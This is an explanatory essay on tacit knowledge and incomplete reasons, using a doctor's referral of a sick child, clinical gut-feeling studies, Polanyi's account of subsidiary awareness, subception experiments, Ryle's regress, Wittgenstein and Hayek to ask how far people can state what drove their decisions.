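# Tacit Knowledge and Incomplete Reasons: Why Agents Cannot Fully Report What Lies Behind Their Decisions

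## What does it mean to report the factors behind a decision?

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that guides what an agent does or judges but that the agent cannot state, or has not stated. Riding a bicycle and recognising a face are the usual examples. Tacit knowledge also guides decisions on which other people depend. A doctor may be right to send a patient to hospital and still give an incomplete or mistaken account of how she decided. Philosophers have argued since the 1940s about how much of such knowledge anyone could put into words. Psychologists have run experiments on the related question of how well people can tell what influenced them.

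Suppose a general practitioner sees a three-year-old girl who has had a cough for two days. Her temperature is normal, her chest sounds clear, and she has none of the textbook warning signs. The doctor has no test results, but he sends her to hospital anyway. When the registrar there asks why, he says she looks ill.

Doctors do have such hunches, and the hunches can be informative. In *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children*, Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues (2012) had doctors in Flanders record two judgements about each of 3890 acutely ill children at the end of the consultation, before any further tests. One was a "clinical impression" that the illness was serious, based on the history, observation and examination. The other was a "gut feeling", defined as an intuition that something was wrong, whether or not the doctor could tell where it came from. The doctors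 judged 3369 of the children not seriously ill, but six of these were later admitted to hospital with a serious infection. The doctors had a gut feeling, or were unsure whether they had one, about 46 of the 3369, including two of the six. The chance of serious infection was therefore about 1 in 560 for the whole group and about 1 in 23 for those 46. With only two such cases, the estimate is imprecise. The likelihood ratio (the number by which a sign multiplies the odds of illness) was 25.5, with a 95% confidence interval of 7.9 to 82.

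### Factors, justifying reasons and reports

Three questions about the girl's referral are easy to confuse: what made the doctor refer her, whether the facts favoured referring her, and what the doctor says about the decision.

A factor is anything that made a difference to the decision, whether or not the doctor knows it. Suppose that here the factors were the girl's half-closed eyelids, her failure to smile, and her mother's remark that she had never seen her daughter like this. The mother's remark is a realistic example, because in Flanders the odds of a gut feeling were about 36 times higher when a parent was concerned that the illness differed from earlier ones. However, the researchers had told the doctors beforehand that an unusually anxious mother might give rise to such a feeling, which may have strengthened the link. Factors need not concern the patient. *What gives rise to clinician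 gut feeling, its influence on management decisions*, which covers 8394 English children with coughs and respiratory infections, reports that the number of years since the clinician qualified contributed independently to whether the clinician felt that something was wrong.

A justifying reason is a consideration that counts in favour of a decision, whether or not it produced that decision. Philosophers usually call this a normative reason and contrast it with a motivating reason, the reason for which someone acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity may well count in its favour, so it could be good policy even if a corrupt minister introduced it because it would benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The entry also allows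 for reasons that explain an action but neither favour it nor motivated the agent. Factors include these as well as motivating reasons, so a doctor's tiredness at the end of a long day is a factor if it tipped the decision.

A report is the agent's own statement of what led to the decision. It is faithful if it names the factors that actually made the difference.

Any of these can be sound when another is not. Suppose the doctor referred the girl because of her eyelids and her mother's remark, and she does have early pneumonia. When the registrar presses him for a reason, he says that she was breathing fast. She was, slightly, and fast breathing is a good reason for referral, but it played no part in his decision, and he would have referred her without it. His decision was right and the reason he gives supports it, but his report of what led him to it is false. He may sincerely believe the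 report, in which case psychologists call it confabulation.

A faithful report can also reveal a bad reason. Another doctor sends a toddler home because the child has diarrhoea, which the doctor takes to mean a stomach bug, and accurately reports that reasoning. In the Flemish data, doctors were less likely to have a gut feeling that something was wrong when a child had diarrhoea. Van den Bruel and colleagues allow that the doctors may already have counted diarrhoea in their clinical assessment, but they note that it can be a presenting symptom of sepsis and think that unexplained diarrhoea in a young child should probably raise concern.

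Or suppose a doctor missed a case of meningitis last month and now refers every child with a cough, including the girl with pneumonia. There were good reasons to refer her, but they played no part in his decision. If he admits this, his report is faithful, and the registrar learns that his referral is no evidence about this particular child's condition.

The registrar can use both kinds of answer. Good justifying reasons help her decide what to do with the girl, but she needs the factors behind the doctor's decision to know how far to rely on his next referral. If she believes that fast breathing led him to refer the girl, she will wrongly expect him to send home a child with the same eyelids and normal breathing.

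### Four ways a report falls short

"She looks ill" mentions none of the three factors. This could have several explanations, and what anyone could do about it depends on the explanation.

A doctor may not know that a factor influenced his decision. Cramer, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of facial cues for acute illness*, a review of 13 studies, write that a patient's appearance often informs clinicians subconsciously. This is plausible but hard to demonstrate. Visser, Rossi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting the Features of Clinical Judgment to Improve Assessment of Disease Severity*, asked clinicians what shaped their first impressions. Seven acute and emergency physicians first agreed on the possible influences, which became a 46-item questionnaire. Staff in a Dutch emergency department then scored 517 adult patients from 1 (not ill) to 10 (extremely ill) and marked the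 items that had contributed. Six items remained after statistical selection, including dry mucous membranes and the patient's "eye glance", and together they explained about 19% of the variation in the scores. Adding age, means of transport, triage urgency and vital signs raised this to about 40%.

Some of the other 60% will be chance. Some will come from nurses, residents and specialists using a ten-point scale differently, and some from signs that matter a great deal in a few patients but drop out of a model fitted to everyone. The figure therefore doesn't show that the rest is knowledge hidden from the clinicians themselves. The same caution applies to the Flemish models, which accounted for only about a third of the variation in gut feeling. An unexplained remainder shows that the researchers' list was incomplete, but not whether the clinicians could have completed it.

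A doctor may instead have access to a factor but lack the words for it. He sees what is wrong around the girl's eyes and has no term for it beyond "ill". *Identification of acutely sick people and facial cues of sickness* (Axelsson, Sundelin and colleagues, 2018) showed that people without medical training can notice such signs too. *Human sickness detection is not dependent on cultural experience* (Arshamian, Sundelin and colleagues, 2021) used photographs of 13 Swedish volunteers, each photographed once about two hours after an injection of a bacterial toxin that sets off an immune response and once after an injection of salt water. People in six communities, three of them traditionally hunter-gatherer groups in the Malay Peninsula and Mexico, told the sick faces from the healthy ones at rates above chance. In debriefing, participants from two of the communities identified droopy eyelids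 as informative. Some people therefore had both access to that cue and words for it, although their later remarks do not establish that they based their choices on it.

Other people can sometimes supply the words. Cramer and colleagues list 35 facial cues of acute illness, including pale lips and a droopy mouth, though most of them come from a single study that nobody has validated elsewhere. A rough test of whether a doctor lacks only the words, or doesn't know which feature prompted the judgment, is whether they can point to the feature or pick it out from a set of photographs. A blank on a questionnaire is less informative. For *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, researchers asked clinicians for the triggers of their impression of a sick child, "if they were able to formulate them". Someone who left the line empty may not have known the trigger, may have known it but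 been unable to describe it, or may have been too busy to answer.

The full waiting room is an example of a different shortfall, in which the agent could state a factor but leaves it out. Often the complete account is too long to give, as with a list of 46 items over the telephone. Other factors seem too obvious to mention. The doctor does not tell the registrar that healthy three-year-olds fidget, though his judgement depended on it. Agents also keep some factors secret. The doctor may prefer not to write in the file that the mother's anxiety decided the matter, or that he feared a complaint. The corrupt minister keeps quiet about her husband's company for the same sort of reason.

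Finally, the doctor may report a factor that the listener cannot use. He tells a student that the look in the girl's eyes is wrong, but the student sees only a tired child. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes a parallel case in which a swimming instructor points to a swimmer and tells a beginner that this is a way he could swim too. She is right and the beginner believes her, but he might still drown if thrown into the pool. Forms and checklists have a milder version of the problem. The Dutch staff who marked the family's behaviour as a contributing factor tended to rate the patient as less ill, whereas in Flanders a parent's worry was associated with more alarm. Someone who saw only the mark on the form would not know whether the family's behaviour had made the staff more or less concerned.

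The answers to most of the harder questions about incomplete reasons depend on which of these failures has occurred. If a doctor has left something out, pressing for more detail may work. If the doctor has no access to the reason, pressing is likely to produce a guess, which may sound better than "she looks ill" did. A doctor who lacks the words needs a better vocabulary, or pictures, while a listener who cannot use the words needs to see more patients. The registrar also has grounds for suspicion if the doctor deliberately left something out, but not if the doctor lacked access, even though both can leave exactly the same gap in the record.

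### Tacit and explicit knowledge

Explicit knowledge is knowledge set out in words, formulas or diagrams that others can use. Tacit knowledge is harder to define, because writers apply the term both to what an agent cannot state and to what the agent merely has not stated. Malik (2021), in *Tacit Knowing*, notes how loosely people use the term and starts from a definition by Georg Hans Neuweg, one of the few recent scholars to have studied it systematically. For Neuweg, tacit knowledge shows itself in behaviour, broadly understood to include perceiving, judging and deciding, and the person who has it cannot explain it fully or adequately, or at all. He adds that in some circumstances an outside observer cannot explain it either, which distinguishes stronger from weaker senses of the term. Malik finds this definition too narrow because it excludes knowledge that people take for granted but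 can produce when a situation calls for it. The doctor's knowledge that three-year-olds fidget would be an example.

The Flemish study suggests how tacit knowledge might become knowledge that a doctor can state. With each additional year of experience, a doctor was about 5% less likely to have a gut feeling separate from the clinical assessment. Van den Bruel and colleagues presume that experienced doctors gradually absorb the features that trigger the feeling into their ordinary assessment. If so, a senior doctor could state part of what a junior colleague knows only tacitly. They did not test this directly, and senior doctors' gut feelings were no better at identifying sick children than those of junior doctors.

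The English data also raise the possibility that outsiders can sometimes write down what the doctor cannot. Pallor, wheeze, fast breathing and a temperature of 37.8 °C or more were among the signs that contributed to the feeling. After adjustment for other associated factors, the feeling was not associated with whether the child came back to the doctor in a worse state. For that outcome at least, the recorded items seem to have included whatever information the feeling provided.

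Many of the factors missing from a report are not knowledge. The doctor's tiredness or his years since qualifying may change his decision, though neither gives him any information about the girl. When someone gives an incomplete account of a decision, such as "I just knew," the decision may rest on something they knew or on a bad mood.

The modern discussion begins with the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949) he attacked the "intellectualist legend", his name for the view that knowing how to do something amounts to knowing facts about it. He argued that considering a fact is itself something people do well or stupidly, so if every intelligent act required a prior act of intelligent considering, nobody could ever begin. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who had turned to philosophy, gave the subject its name in *Personal Knowledge* (1958). *The Tacit Dimension* (1966)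 starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell", which Polanyi explained with a theory of two kinds of awareness. Other fields took up one or both men's ideas. By the early 1980s, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, psychologists and neuroscientists were using Ryle's distinction to discuss their findings. The sociologist Harry Collins used tacit knowledge to explain why Western laboratories struggled for years to repeat a Moscow team's measurements on sapphire, and came to trust them only after scientists from both sides had done the measuring together. In the study of firms, Ikujiro Nonaka proposed from 1990 onwards that companies create new knowledge partly by converting tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge, which Polanyi held to be impossible.

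## Why did Polanyi think we know more than we can tell?

Polanyi's argument starts from how attention works. The doctor who thought the girl looked ill had his mind on her condition. He relied on her eyelids and her failure to smile, but he was not thinking about either of them. Polanyi's term for awareness of what one is attending to is focal awareness. Subsidiary awareness is his term for awareness of things one relies on while attending to something else. In *Tacit Knowing: Its Bearing on Some Problems of Philosophy* (1962), he used the distinction to argue that people cannot fully state what they are relying on. The argument has roughly these steps:

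1. People attend to a whole, such as a face or a skilled performance, by relying on its particulars, meaning the features or movements that make it up.
2. While they rely on the particulars in this way, they know them only through what they contribute to the whole.
3. Attending to a particular in itself stops it from working as a clue to the whole.
4. People can tell only what they attend to.
5. So nobody can fully tell the particulars while using them.

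Polanyi does not number the steps of his argument, and the fourth is easy to miss. He writes that we can tell what we know focally but are "uncertain, or entirely ignorant" of what we know only by relying on it. The argument needs this step because otherwise someone might be able to report the particulars without turning their attention to them.

Subsidiary awareness can be conscious. Polanyi says a skier racing downhill is intensely aware of controlling his whole body but could not tell by what principles he keeps his balance. *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966) distinguishes clues that people cannot experience, such as the contraction of the eye muscles, from clues at the edge of vision that they could look at if they chose. Both kinds affect what people see. If you look at your finger through a pinhole in a sheet of paper and move the finger towards your eye, it seems to swell because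 the paper hides the surroundings that normally keep its apparent size constant.

The third step is the most open to doubt. Polanyi argues partly from logic that nobody can rely on a thing to see something else while attending only to that thing. This is true, but people rarely attend to anything so exclusively. A doctor can glance at a girl's eyelids without losing sight of the fact that she is ill. The argument works only if ordinary, partial attention also interferes, and only observation can settle whether it does. Polanyi offers mostly familiar observations. A batsman who looks at his bat instead of the ball misses the stroke, and the meaning of "table" fades for anyone who says it twenty times while listening to the sound. In 1966 Polanyi added the pianist who paralyses himself by concentrating on his fingers, but admitted that the destruction of meaning is "hardly ever complete". The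 conclusion should therefore also be a matter of degree. People can tell something about what they are relying on, though doing so makes them use it somewhat less well.

### The cyclist, the face and the distorted room

Polanyi's cases all have this structure, but they differ in what prevents the person from naming the particulars.

The cyclist has never attended to the individual movements that keep her balanced. She may have no idea how she balances, or an entirely wrong idea, and still ride well. Polanyi argues that she must know how to make these movements, since she could not ride otherwise, and that she therefore knows something she cannot tell.

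Physics can supply part of what she leaves out. A rider who tips to one side recovers by steering towards that side. Polanyi states the rule that the radius of the curve should be proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of imbalance. For a steady turn, the exact version is

r = v² / (g tan θ)

where r is the radius of the curve, v the speed, g the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²) and θ the angle by which bicycle and rider lean from the vertical. The formula comes from balancing two turning effects about the point where the tyres meet the road. Gravity tips the leaning rider further over, with an effect proportional to g sin θ, while the turn tends to throw her upright, with an effect proportional to (v²/r) cos θ. Setting the two equal gives the formula. When the angle is small, tan θ is nearly the same as θ in radians, so the radius varies as Polanyi's rule requires.

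At 5 m/s (18 km/h) and a lean of 10°, tan θ is about 0.176, so the radius is 25/(9.81 × 0.176), or about 14.5 m. Halving the lean to 5° roughly doubles the radius to 29 m. Doubling the speed at a 10° lean quadruples the radius from 14.5 m to about 58 m.

A beginner who memorises all this will still fall off. To use the formula she would need to know her speed and her lean, and both change while she works out the answer. The formula also gives only the curve that balances a particular lean, not how hard to push the handlebars to get onto that curve or when to stop. Polanyi concludes that such knowledge is "ineffectual, unless known tacitly", though Harry Collins later traced the failure to how slowly people calculate. Polanyi's second example depends less on speed. Someone who puts on spectacles that swap left and right knows exactly what correction to make, yet goes about helplessly for days.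 Eventually he learns to see with them, without knowing how.

A familiar face is hard to describe for a different reason, because its features are too many and too fine. Almost any description of a friend also fits millions of strangers, though you could tell the friend from all of them at a glance. Polanyi cites a method the British police used to build a likeness from a witness's memory. The witness picked the closest matches from slides of 550 facial characteristics, such as different eyes, lips and chins, but the composite picture could serve only as one clue among others. Even a photograph may not be enough. The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated to identify his suspected accomplice, a man called Gold, from photographs, and recognised him only after seeing a film of him walking about.

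The police slides are also partly evidence against Polanyi. A witness who cannot describe a chin in words may be able to pick it out from a set of pictures, so she could express some of what she knew if she had a better way to do it. Polanyi replied in *The Tacit Dimension* that the witness knew the face before anyone showed her the slides, and that she still cannot tell how she matches a remembered chin to a picture. Both points seem right, but the first makes his claim much more modest, since it now concerns what a person can tell at a particular time and with particular means.

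Polanyi thought medical diagnosis works like face recognition. Textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but he says the list is useless until the student has learnt to apply it at the bedside. Students struggle for weeks before they can make out the true shapes in an X-ray of a lung. The girl's case also shows that something we recognise from clues can itself be a clue to something else. Her eyelids are clues to her looking ill, and her looking ill is a clue to an infection. This may be why the doctor told the registrar "She looks ill" and didn't mention her eyelids. He could attend to her looking ill, but the eyelids were one level below that.

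Someone who uses a stick as a probe in the dark can say that he is relying on the stick. At first he notices it jerking against his palm. As he learns to use it, he stops feeling the jerks as such and instead feels the far end of the stick striking objects. If he turned his attention back to his palm, he would feel the jerks again, but they would no longer help him detect a kerb two feet away. Polanyi generalises from this that a clue looks different once someone isolates it and that it stops working as a clue.

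In the distorted room, the particulars lie in the past. Adelbert Ames built a room in which a small boy in one far corner looks taller than a man in the other. The room is skewed so that the boy's corner is nearer to the observer, but from the one viewing point its corners form the same angles as an ordinary room's, so the observer takes it for one. Hermann von Helmholtz had explained such illusions in the nineteenth century as unconscious reasoning. The unconscious premise here would be that rooms are rectangular, so a boy whose head touches the ceiling must be taller than a man with a foot of space above him.

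Polanyi objects that the observer could just as well have started from the premise that young boys are smaller than grown men and inferred that the room was crooked, in which case there would be no illusion. The supposed reasoning does not explain why the observer relies on one premise rather than the other. Polanyi attributes the illusion to the combined influence of the thousands of normal rooms she has seen, few of which she can remember. He cites evidence that people who have seen fewer such rooms are less susceptible. Other clues can outweigh this experience, and if the observer taps the wall with a stick, at some point she sees the room as crooked.

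The observer could not list those rooms however hard she tried to remember them, which makes this a stronger case than the cyclist or the face. The word "awareness" also fits this case worst. A room she saw at the age of four and then forgot may have changed how she sees corners without her now being aware of it in any sense. If so, the forgotten rooms are factors in her judgement just as her childhood meals were factors in her growth, and she can't be expected to list either.

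### Experiments on subception

In everyday cases, we may doubt whether a person really cannot name the particulars or just hasn't tried. Polanyi thought experiments had removed that doubt. The psychologists Richard Lazarus and Robert McCleary had coined the word "subception" for responding to something one cannot correctly identify. As Polanyi describes their experiment, they briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain syllables. People soon anticipated the shock when a shock syllable appeared, as shown by a change in the electrical properties of their skin, although they named the wrong syllables when questioned. *Laboratory Studies of Behavior Without Awareness* (Adams, 1957) reports that this reaction was significantly more frequent for shock syllables than for the others, even when people failed to identify them.

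Polanyi took the result to show that people had learnt when to expect a shock without being able to tell what made them expect it. The design does not quite support this. *Reflections on Eriksen's seminal essay on discrimination, performance and learning without awareness* (Blake, 2020) places the experiment among those that first established the reaction with clearly visible stimuli and only then made the stimuli hard to see. People could therefore have noticed during the training which syllables brought shocks. Later, they could not say which syllable had just flashed past, but this failure to report a perception does not show that they had learnt something they could not state.

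Charles Eriksen and James Kuethe studied something closer to the kind of learning Polanyi had in mind. They gave people shocks for some of their answers in a word-association task. Some people learnt to avoid those answers without realising it. Polanyi notes that others avoided the shocks deliberately and behaved differently as a result.

His third main example was *Escape and Avoidance Conditioning in Human Subjects* (Hefferline, Keenan and Harford, 1959). The researchers attached electrodes to each person's left hand and amplified the muscle signals by a factor of a million. For each person they chose a size of thumb twitch that was too small to see and occurred no more than once every minute or two. The person then listened through earphones to music with an unpleasantly loud hum over it. For the next hour, whenever a twitch of that size occurred, the experimenter pressed a key that silenced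 the hum for 15 seconds or, if it was already silent, postponed its return by 15 seconds.

Twelve of the 24 adults gave usable records, three in each of four groups that differed in what the researchers had told them:

| What people knew | What happened |
|---|---|
| They thought the study concerned the effect of noise on body tension | All three twitched more and more often |
| An invisibly small response would stop the noise, and they had to find it | All three twitched more often, though two soon gave up searching |
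| The response was a tiny twitch of the left thumb | Only one twitched more often in the way that counted |
| The same, with a meter showing their muscle signals for the first half-hour | All three silenced the noise more often than anyone else, even after the meter had gone |

The people who thought the study was about tension still believed afterwards that they had been passive victims of the noise, and seemed astounded to learn that they had controlled it. One of those searching for the response was sure it consisted of subtle rowing movements with both hands, tiny wriggles of both ankles, a slight shift of the jaw to the left, and breathing out.

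The two people who knew about the thumb but failed to learn were so busy twitching on purpose that the tiny twitch had little chance to occur. This fits Polanyi's claim that attending to a movement can keep it from serving its purpose. But Hefferline and colleagues ran a small study, with no comparison group for whom the noise came and went regardless of what the thumb did, so the noise itself may have caused some of the extra twitching. The twitch was also something people did rather than a cue for judgment like the girl's eyelids, so the experiment bears more directly on the cyclist than on the doctor.

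### Eriksen's criticism

Eriksen became the best-known critic of this research. Polanyi wrote that the controversy ended in 1960 when Eriksen confirmed the experiments of Lazarus and McCleary and accepted them as evidence of subception. Blake describes the same 1960 review very differently, reporting that Eriksen found "no convincing evidence" that people can respond differently to stimuli too weak for them to tell apart in words. Perhaps Polanyi meant that Eriksen accepted the measurements, though Eriksen evidently did not accept what others inferred from them.

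One of Eriksen's complaints was that researchers had analysed the relation between skin reactions and verbal answers too simply. Suppose a flash shows either a shock syllable or a harmless one, and that a person's skin reaction and her spoken answer are each right 70% of the time, with independent errors. The two measures are equally accurate, but selecting the trials on which one failed will make the other look better. When her spoken answer is wrong, her skin reaction is still right 70% of the time, so her body may seem to have recognised something that she did not. But when her skin reaction is wrong, her spoken answer is also right 70% of the time.

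Eriksen also suspected that people were perceiving less than researchers supposed. In a study by Norman Dixon, people saw twelve words, too dim and brief to read, and guessed after each one, never correctly. A week later they received a list of the words, heard their guesses read out, and matched guesses to words better than chance. Dixon concluded that they had unconsciously perceived the words. As Blake recounts, Eriksen and a colleague reproduced the result but added control conditions, including words shown upside down. The controls indicated that people were probably using the structure of the words, such as the number of letters, rather than their meaning.

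Adams had already found that most of the evidence for behaviour without awareness was hard to reproduce. He made an exception for experiments in which people know what they are trying to tell apart but feel that they are only guessing. In 1884 Charles Peirce and Joseph Jastrow had asked people to judge changes in weight on a fingertip, and people did better than chance even when they had no confidence in their answer. The effect is real, but it doesn't resemble Polanyi's cases very closely. The person judging the weight knows which cue matters but doubts that she can detect it, whereas someone recognising a friend is confident of the answer but cannot say which cues produced it.

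Eriksen did accept a claim that is more useful to Polanyi, that perceptible cues can guide people who are unaware of them. He thought the evidence for this was more plausible and "somewhat more substantial", and wrote that people constantly use such cues to see depth and to see shapes and sizes as constant. Blake cites later experiments that point the same way, in which people searching for a target among complex figures unwittingly pick up regularities in how the figures are arranged, as their performance shows. Later work has also again found skin reactions to stimuli that people cannot identify. In *Pavlovian Conditioning to Social Stimuli*, when a mask hid the faces, people's skin reactions distinguished faces paired with shock from control faces just as well, but their ratings of whether to expect a shock did so much less well.

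Polanyi's argument would lose little without the subception experiments, which used syllables and shocks. It requires only that a doctor can rely on a sick child's eyelids, which are in plain view, while attending to something else. Polanyi said he would not have relied so heavily on subception if he had not already established the structure of tacit knowing from richer evidence.

### Motion studies, teaching and maxims

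Polanyi himself raised the two objections that remain. One is that motion studies (detailed recordings of how skilled people move) can identify the particulars that the performer could not name. Polanyi replies that the performer knew how to make the movements before anyone studied them, and at that time could not tell what they were. He adds that motion studies are always incomplete, since a learner who knows the fragments of a skill must still find the knack of putting them together.

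The first reply concedes a lot, because if a motion study can reveal how a cyclist balances, then someone else could find out what she could not tell and explain it to her. The second reply is stronger, but it holds only if the study lists movements and leaves out their timing and coordination. A better study might include both. The cyclist would probably still need practice to benefit from the description, but that would not make it incomplete.

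The other objection is that people teach skills, so they must be able to convey what they know. Polanyi answers that instructions always leave a gap, which the pupil has to bridge by an intelligent effort. Even defining a word for something in the world eventually requires pointing to examples, and the pupil must work out what they have in common. A pupil who succeeds has discovered something that the teacher could not tell him. He can then do the thing but, like the teacher, cannot say how.

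Polanyi illustrates this with a driving manual. Someone who has never seen a car memorizes the manual, identifies the parts from the illustrations, and sits at the wheel to follow the instructions. As he improves, Polanyi says, the text moves to the back of his mind, and skilled operations almost entirely replace it. The instructions were useful only because the learner could connect them to pedals and bends in the road.

 

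Being told how to do something is often not enough to be able to do it, but this does not show that the teacher has left anything unsaid. A swimming instructor might name every movement correctly and still have a pupil who could not perform them.

Because of this gap, Polanyi thought that analysing an art can yield only maxims, which are rules whose application is itself an art. To replace a doctor's judgement with explicit rules, someone would have to specify both the particulars the doctor relies on and how they combine. The list of facial cues from Cramer and colleagues supplies some of the particulars but leaves its users to combine them. "Be suspicious of half-closed eyelids" is a maxim. A doctor who follows it must still judge whether a child is ill or has just missed a nap, and any further rule for deciding that would also take judgement to apply.

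Maxims can still improve a skill. Polanyi says that people who pick out the features of a face or a disease tend to lose sight of the whole, but understand it more deeply if they then put the features back together. He thought the same of criticism in art and literature. His argument against a complete set of rules is weaker. He says it would turn every art into mathematically prescribed operations and so destroy it. But a description of what a pianist does would not force any pianist to play by consulting it. And if complete rules would spoil an art, that would be a reason to regret them but would not show that they are impossible.

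### During the decision and afterwards

If the argument works, it shows a limit on what people can tell while they are using what they know. But the registrar asks the doctor for his clues after he has formed his impression, when he is free to think about the girl's eyelids for as long as he likes. Polanyi accepts that people can make their knowledge less tacit by switching their attention to the particulars. He also says that in the syllable experiments people could readily observe the particulars once these had been identified.

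Polanyi would need a further premise to show that the doctor cannot tell even afterwards. One possible premise is that the doctor cannot access the particulars, because he never felt them, as with the thumb twitch, or has forgotten them, as with the rooms. This is plausible in some cases but has to be shown in each. Another is that the clues change when he attends to them. Perhaps the eyelids looked alarming as part of the girl's face but look unremarkable by themselves. He can still tell the registrar about the eyelids, because that only requires him to pick out the right feature, which he can do without recovering how it looked at the time.

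An outside observer poses a harder problem for Polanyi. He allows that a physiologist might trace all the relevant clues in an act of seeing, but replies that the physiologist would still not see what the subject sees. This is probably true, but someone who wants to know why a doctor referred a child only needs to know which clues mattered and how, not to share the doctor's experience. To show that she couldn't learn this, Polanyi would have to show that nobody could state how the clues combine, for instance because the significance of half-closed eyelids depends on the rest of the child in more ways than any set of rules could cover. He points out that all attempts to write strict rules for deriving general laws from experience have failed, and that each new instance differs in every detail from the last. The past failures are some evidence that the task is impossible, but we would also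 expect them if it were only very difficult.

Polanyi also argues more generally that people must tacitly understand any explicit statement before they can use it. He concludes that "a wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable". Even if he is right, it does not follow that there is any particular thing that nobody could state, because another statement might express what the first one left tacit.

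Switching attention may also fail to show the doctor what moved him. Suppose he goes back to the girl, looks carefully, and notices both her eyelids and her slightly fast breathing. Both are now in focal awareness, so he can describe them. Only the eyelids influenced his decision, but how the two features look to him on the second visit may not reveal that. He would have to know whether he would still have referred her if her eyes had been wide open.

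## Is tacit knowledge impossible to state, or only unstated?

Even if the doctor cannot say what made him refer the girl, a researcher might be able to, by filming his consultations and comparing the children he refers with those he sends home. How much of his knowledge she could state depends on the sense in which it is tacit. Knowledge is tacit in the weak sense if nobody has yet put it into propositions, meaning statements that are true or false, and in the strong sense if nobody ever could.

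Neuweg draws the line differently. As Malik explains, knowledge is tacit in Neuweg's weak sense when the person who has it cannot state it but an observer can. The doctor may have knowledge of all these kinds. He could easily say that healthy three-year-olds fidget but has never had a reason to. He may be unable to say that half-closed eyelids alarm him, though the researcher could discover this from her films. And perhaps nobody could write down how much the eyelids matter in a child who has also missed her nap.

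Malik counts Polanyi as a defender of the strong sense. But Polanyi's argument about attention shows only a limit on what people can tell while they are using their knowledge, so defending the strong sense requires another argument.

### Ryle's regress

Ryle's argument against the intellectualist legend, which he gave in a 1945 lecture and again in *The Concept of Mind*, runs as follows:

1. Suppose that doing anything intelligently requires first considering a proposition about how to do it.
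2. Considering a proposition is itself something people do, and they can do it intelligently or stupidly.
3. To do it intelligently, they would first have to consider another proposition, about how to consider the original one.
4. That would require considering yet another proposition, and so on without end.
5. Nobody can get through an endless series of acts before doing anything.
6. People do act intelligently, so the supposition is false.

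Someone can consider a proposition stupidly, even a true one. A doctor knows hundreds of maxims, and "Be suspicious of half-closed eyelids" helps only if he thinks of it at the right moment and sees that it applies to the child in front of him. If he thinks of a maxim about sprained ankles instead, he has considered a true proposition stupidly. In Ryle's own example, a clever chess player tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical tip he can think of. The opponent memorises them and recites them perfectly but still plays badly.

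The philosophers Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in *Knowing How* (2001) that people can use a fact they know without a separate act of considering it. In an example they took from Carl Ginet, someone leaving a room turns the knob and pushes, using her knowledge that this opens the door, without saying anything to herself about doors. If "considering" a fact means something like saying it to oneself, people can use facts without considering them, and the regress never starts. "Considering" could instead mean whatever goes on automatically as she turns the knob, but that is no more intelligent or stupid than digestion, so the regress stops there.

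A follower of Ryle can answer that a player still needs something that makes him use the right fact at the right moment, and that the stupid chess player lacked it. This is a fair answer, but it shows only that having a set of statements is not enough for playing chess well. The strong sense requires that the clever player knew something no statement could describe, and that does not follow. He may have left out when to use each tip, or he may have described everything to someone who could not use it.

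### Achilles, the Tortoise and the pupil

Ryle drew on Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895). The Tortoise accepts premise A, that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and premise B, that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. He does not yet accept the conclusion, Z, that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles gets him to accept C, that if A and B are true then Z must be true. The Tortoise still sees no need to accept Z, so Achilles adds D, that if A, B and C are true then Z must be true. Months later they are still adding steps, and Achilles has a thousand and one in his notebook.

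The usual moral is that drawing a conclusion is different from accepting another premise. Someone who accepts A and B still has to infer Z, and adding premises can't replace that step. But Achilles had no trouble stating in C exactly what the Tortoise was failing to do, and a logic textbook gives the general rule in one line. The story shows that an accurate statement can be useless to someone who doesn't act on it.

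Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) also questions whether a statement can settle what counts as acting on it. A teacher trains a pupil to continue series of numbers and tells him to keep adding 2. The pupil does well up to 1000 and then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil says that he went on in the same way. The teacher could explain "add 2" with another rule, but the pupil might misunderstand that rule too. Similarly, someone might react to a pointing hand by looking from the fingertip towards the wrist, and a second hand pointing at the first would not help him.

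On one reading, the statement of a rule never captures everything known by a person who understands it, and tacit knowledge is what the statement leaves out. Harry Collins took this view in *Changing Order* (1985), and in *Refining the Tacit* (2013) he calls Wittgenstein's later philosophy a "dominant role model." He argued that since everyone knows the right way to go on, a rule must involve more than anyone can specify. For example, members of a society can all tell when "2, 4, 6, 8" continues with "10, 12, 14" and when it continues with "who do we appreciate?"

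The philosopher John McDowell reads Wittgenstein as denying that there is such a gap. On this reading, people brought up with signposts can follow one without first interpreting it. This fits Wittgenstein's remark that a teacher gives the pupil every explanation he could give himself, which leaves no further piece of knowledge for the pupil to guess.

If McDowell is right, whether a statement is complete depends on who will use it. An ordinary schoolchild can follow "Add 2" without further explanation, though no statement would be enough for Wittgenstein's pupil. The registrar has had much the same training as the doctor, so she may learn what she needs from "half-closed eyelids, and she wouldn't smile". Someone who had never examined a child would learn much less from it. People may disagree about whether knowledge can be stated partly because they have different listeners in mind.

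### Can a mind describe itself?

Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Sensory Order* (1952) that no mind can fully explain its own workings. He thought of the mind as a system that classifies stimuli, treating some as alike and others as different. Explaining something also involves classifying it. A classifying system needs a different response for each class it distinguishes, so Hayek concluded that it must be more complex than the things it classifies. To explain itself fully, a mind would have to be more complex than itself, which is impossible.

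For example, a device with ten on-off switches has 2¹⁰, or 1024, possible states. To register which state it is in, it would need a different response for each, which would take all ten switches and leave none for sorting anything else. An eleventh switch would not help, because it would double the number of states to register.

The argument works only if "explain fully" sets a demanding standard. A system can produce a full description of its own parts, since a programmer can write a program that prints its own complete text. Hayek could correctly reply that the printed text doesn't describe what the program will do in every situation. But a doctor reporting one decision doesn't need to know what he would do in every situation, only which things made the difference in this girl's case.

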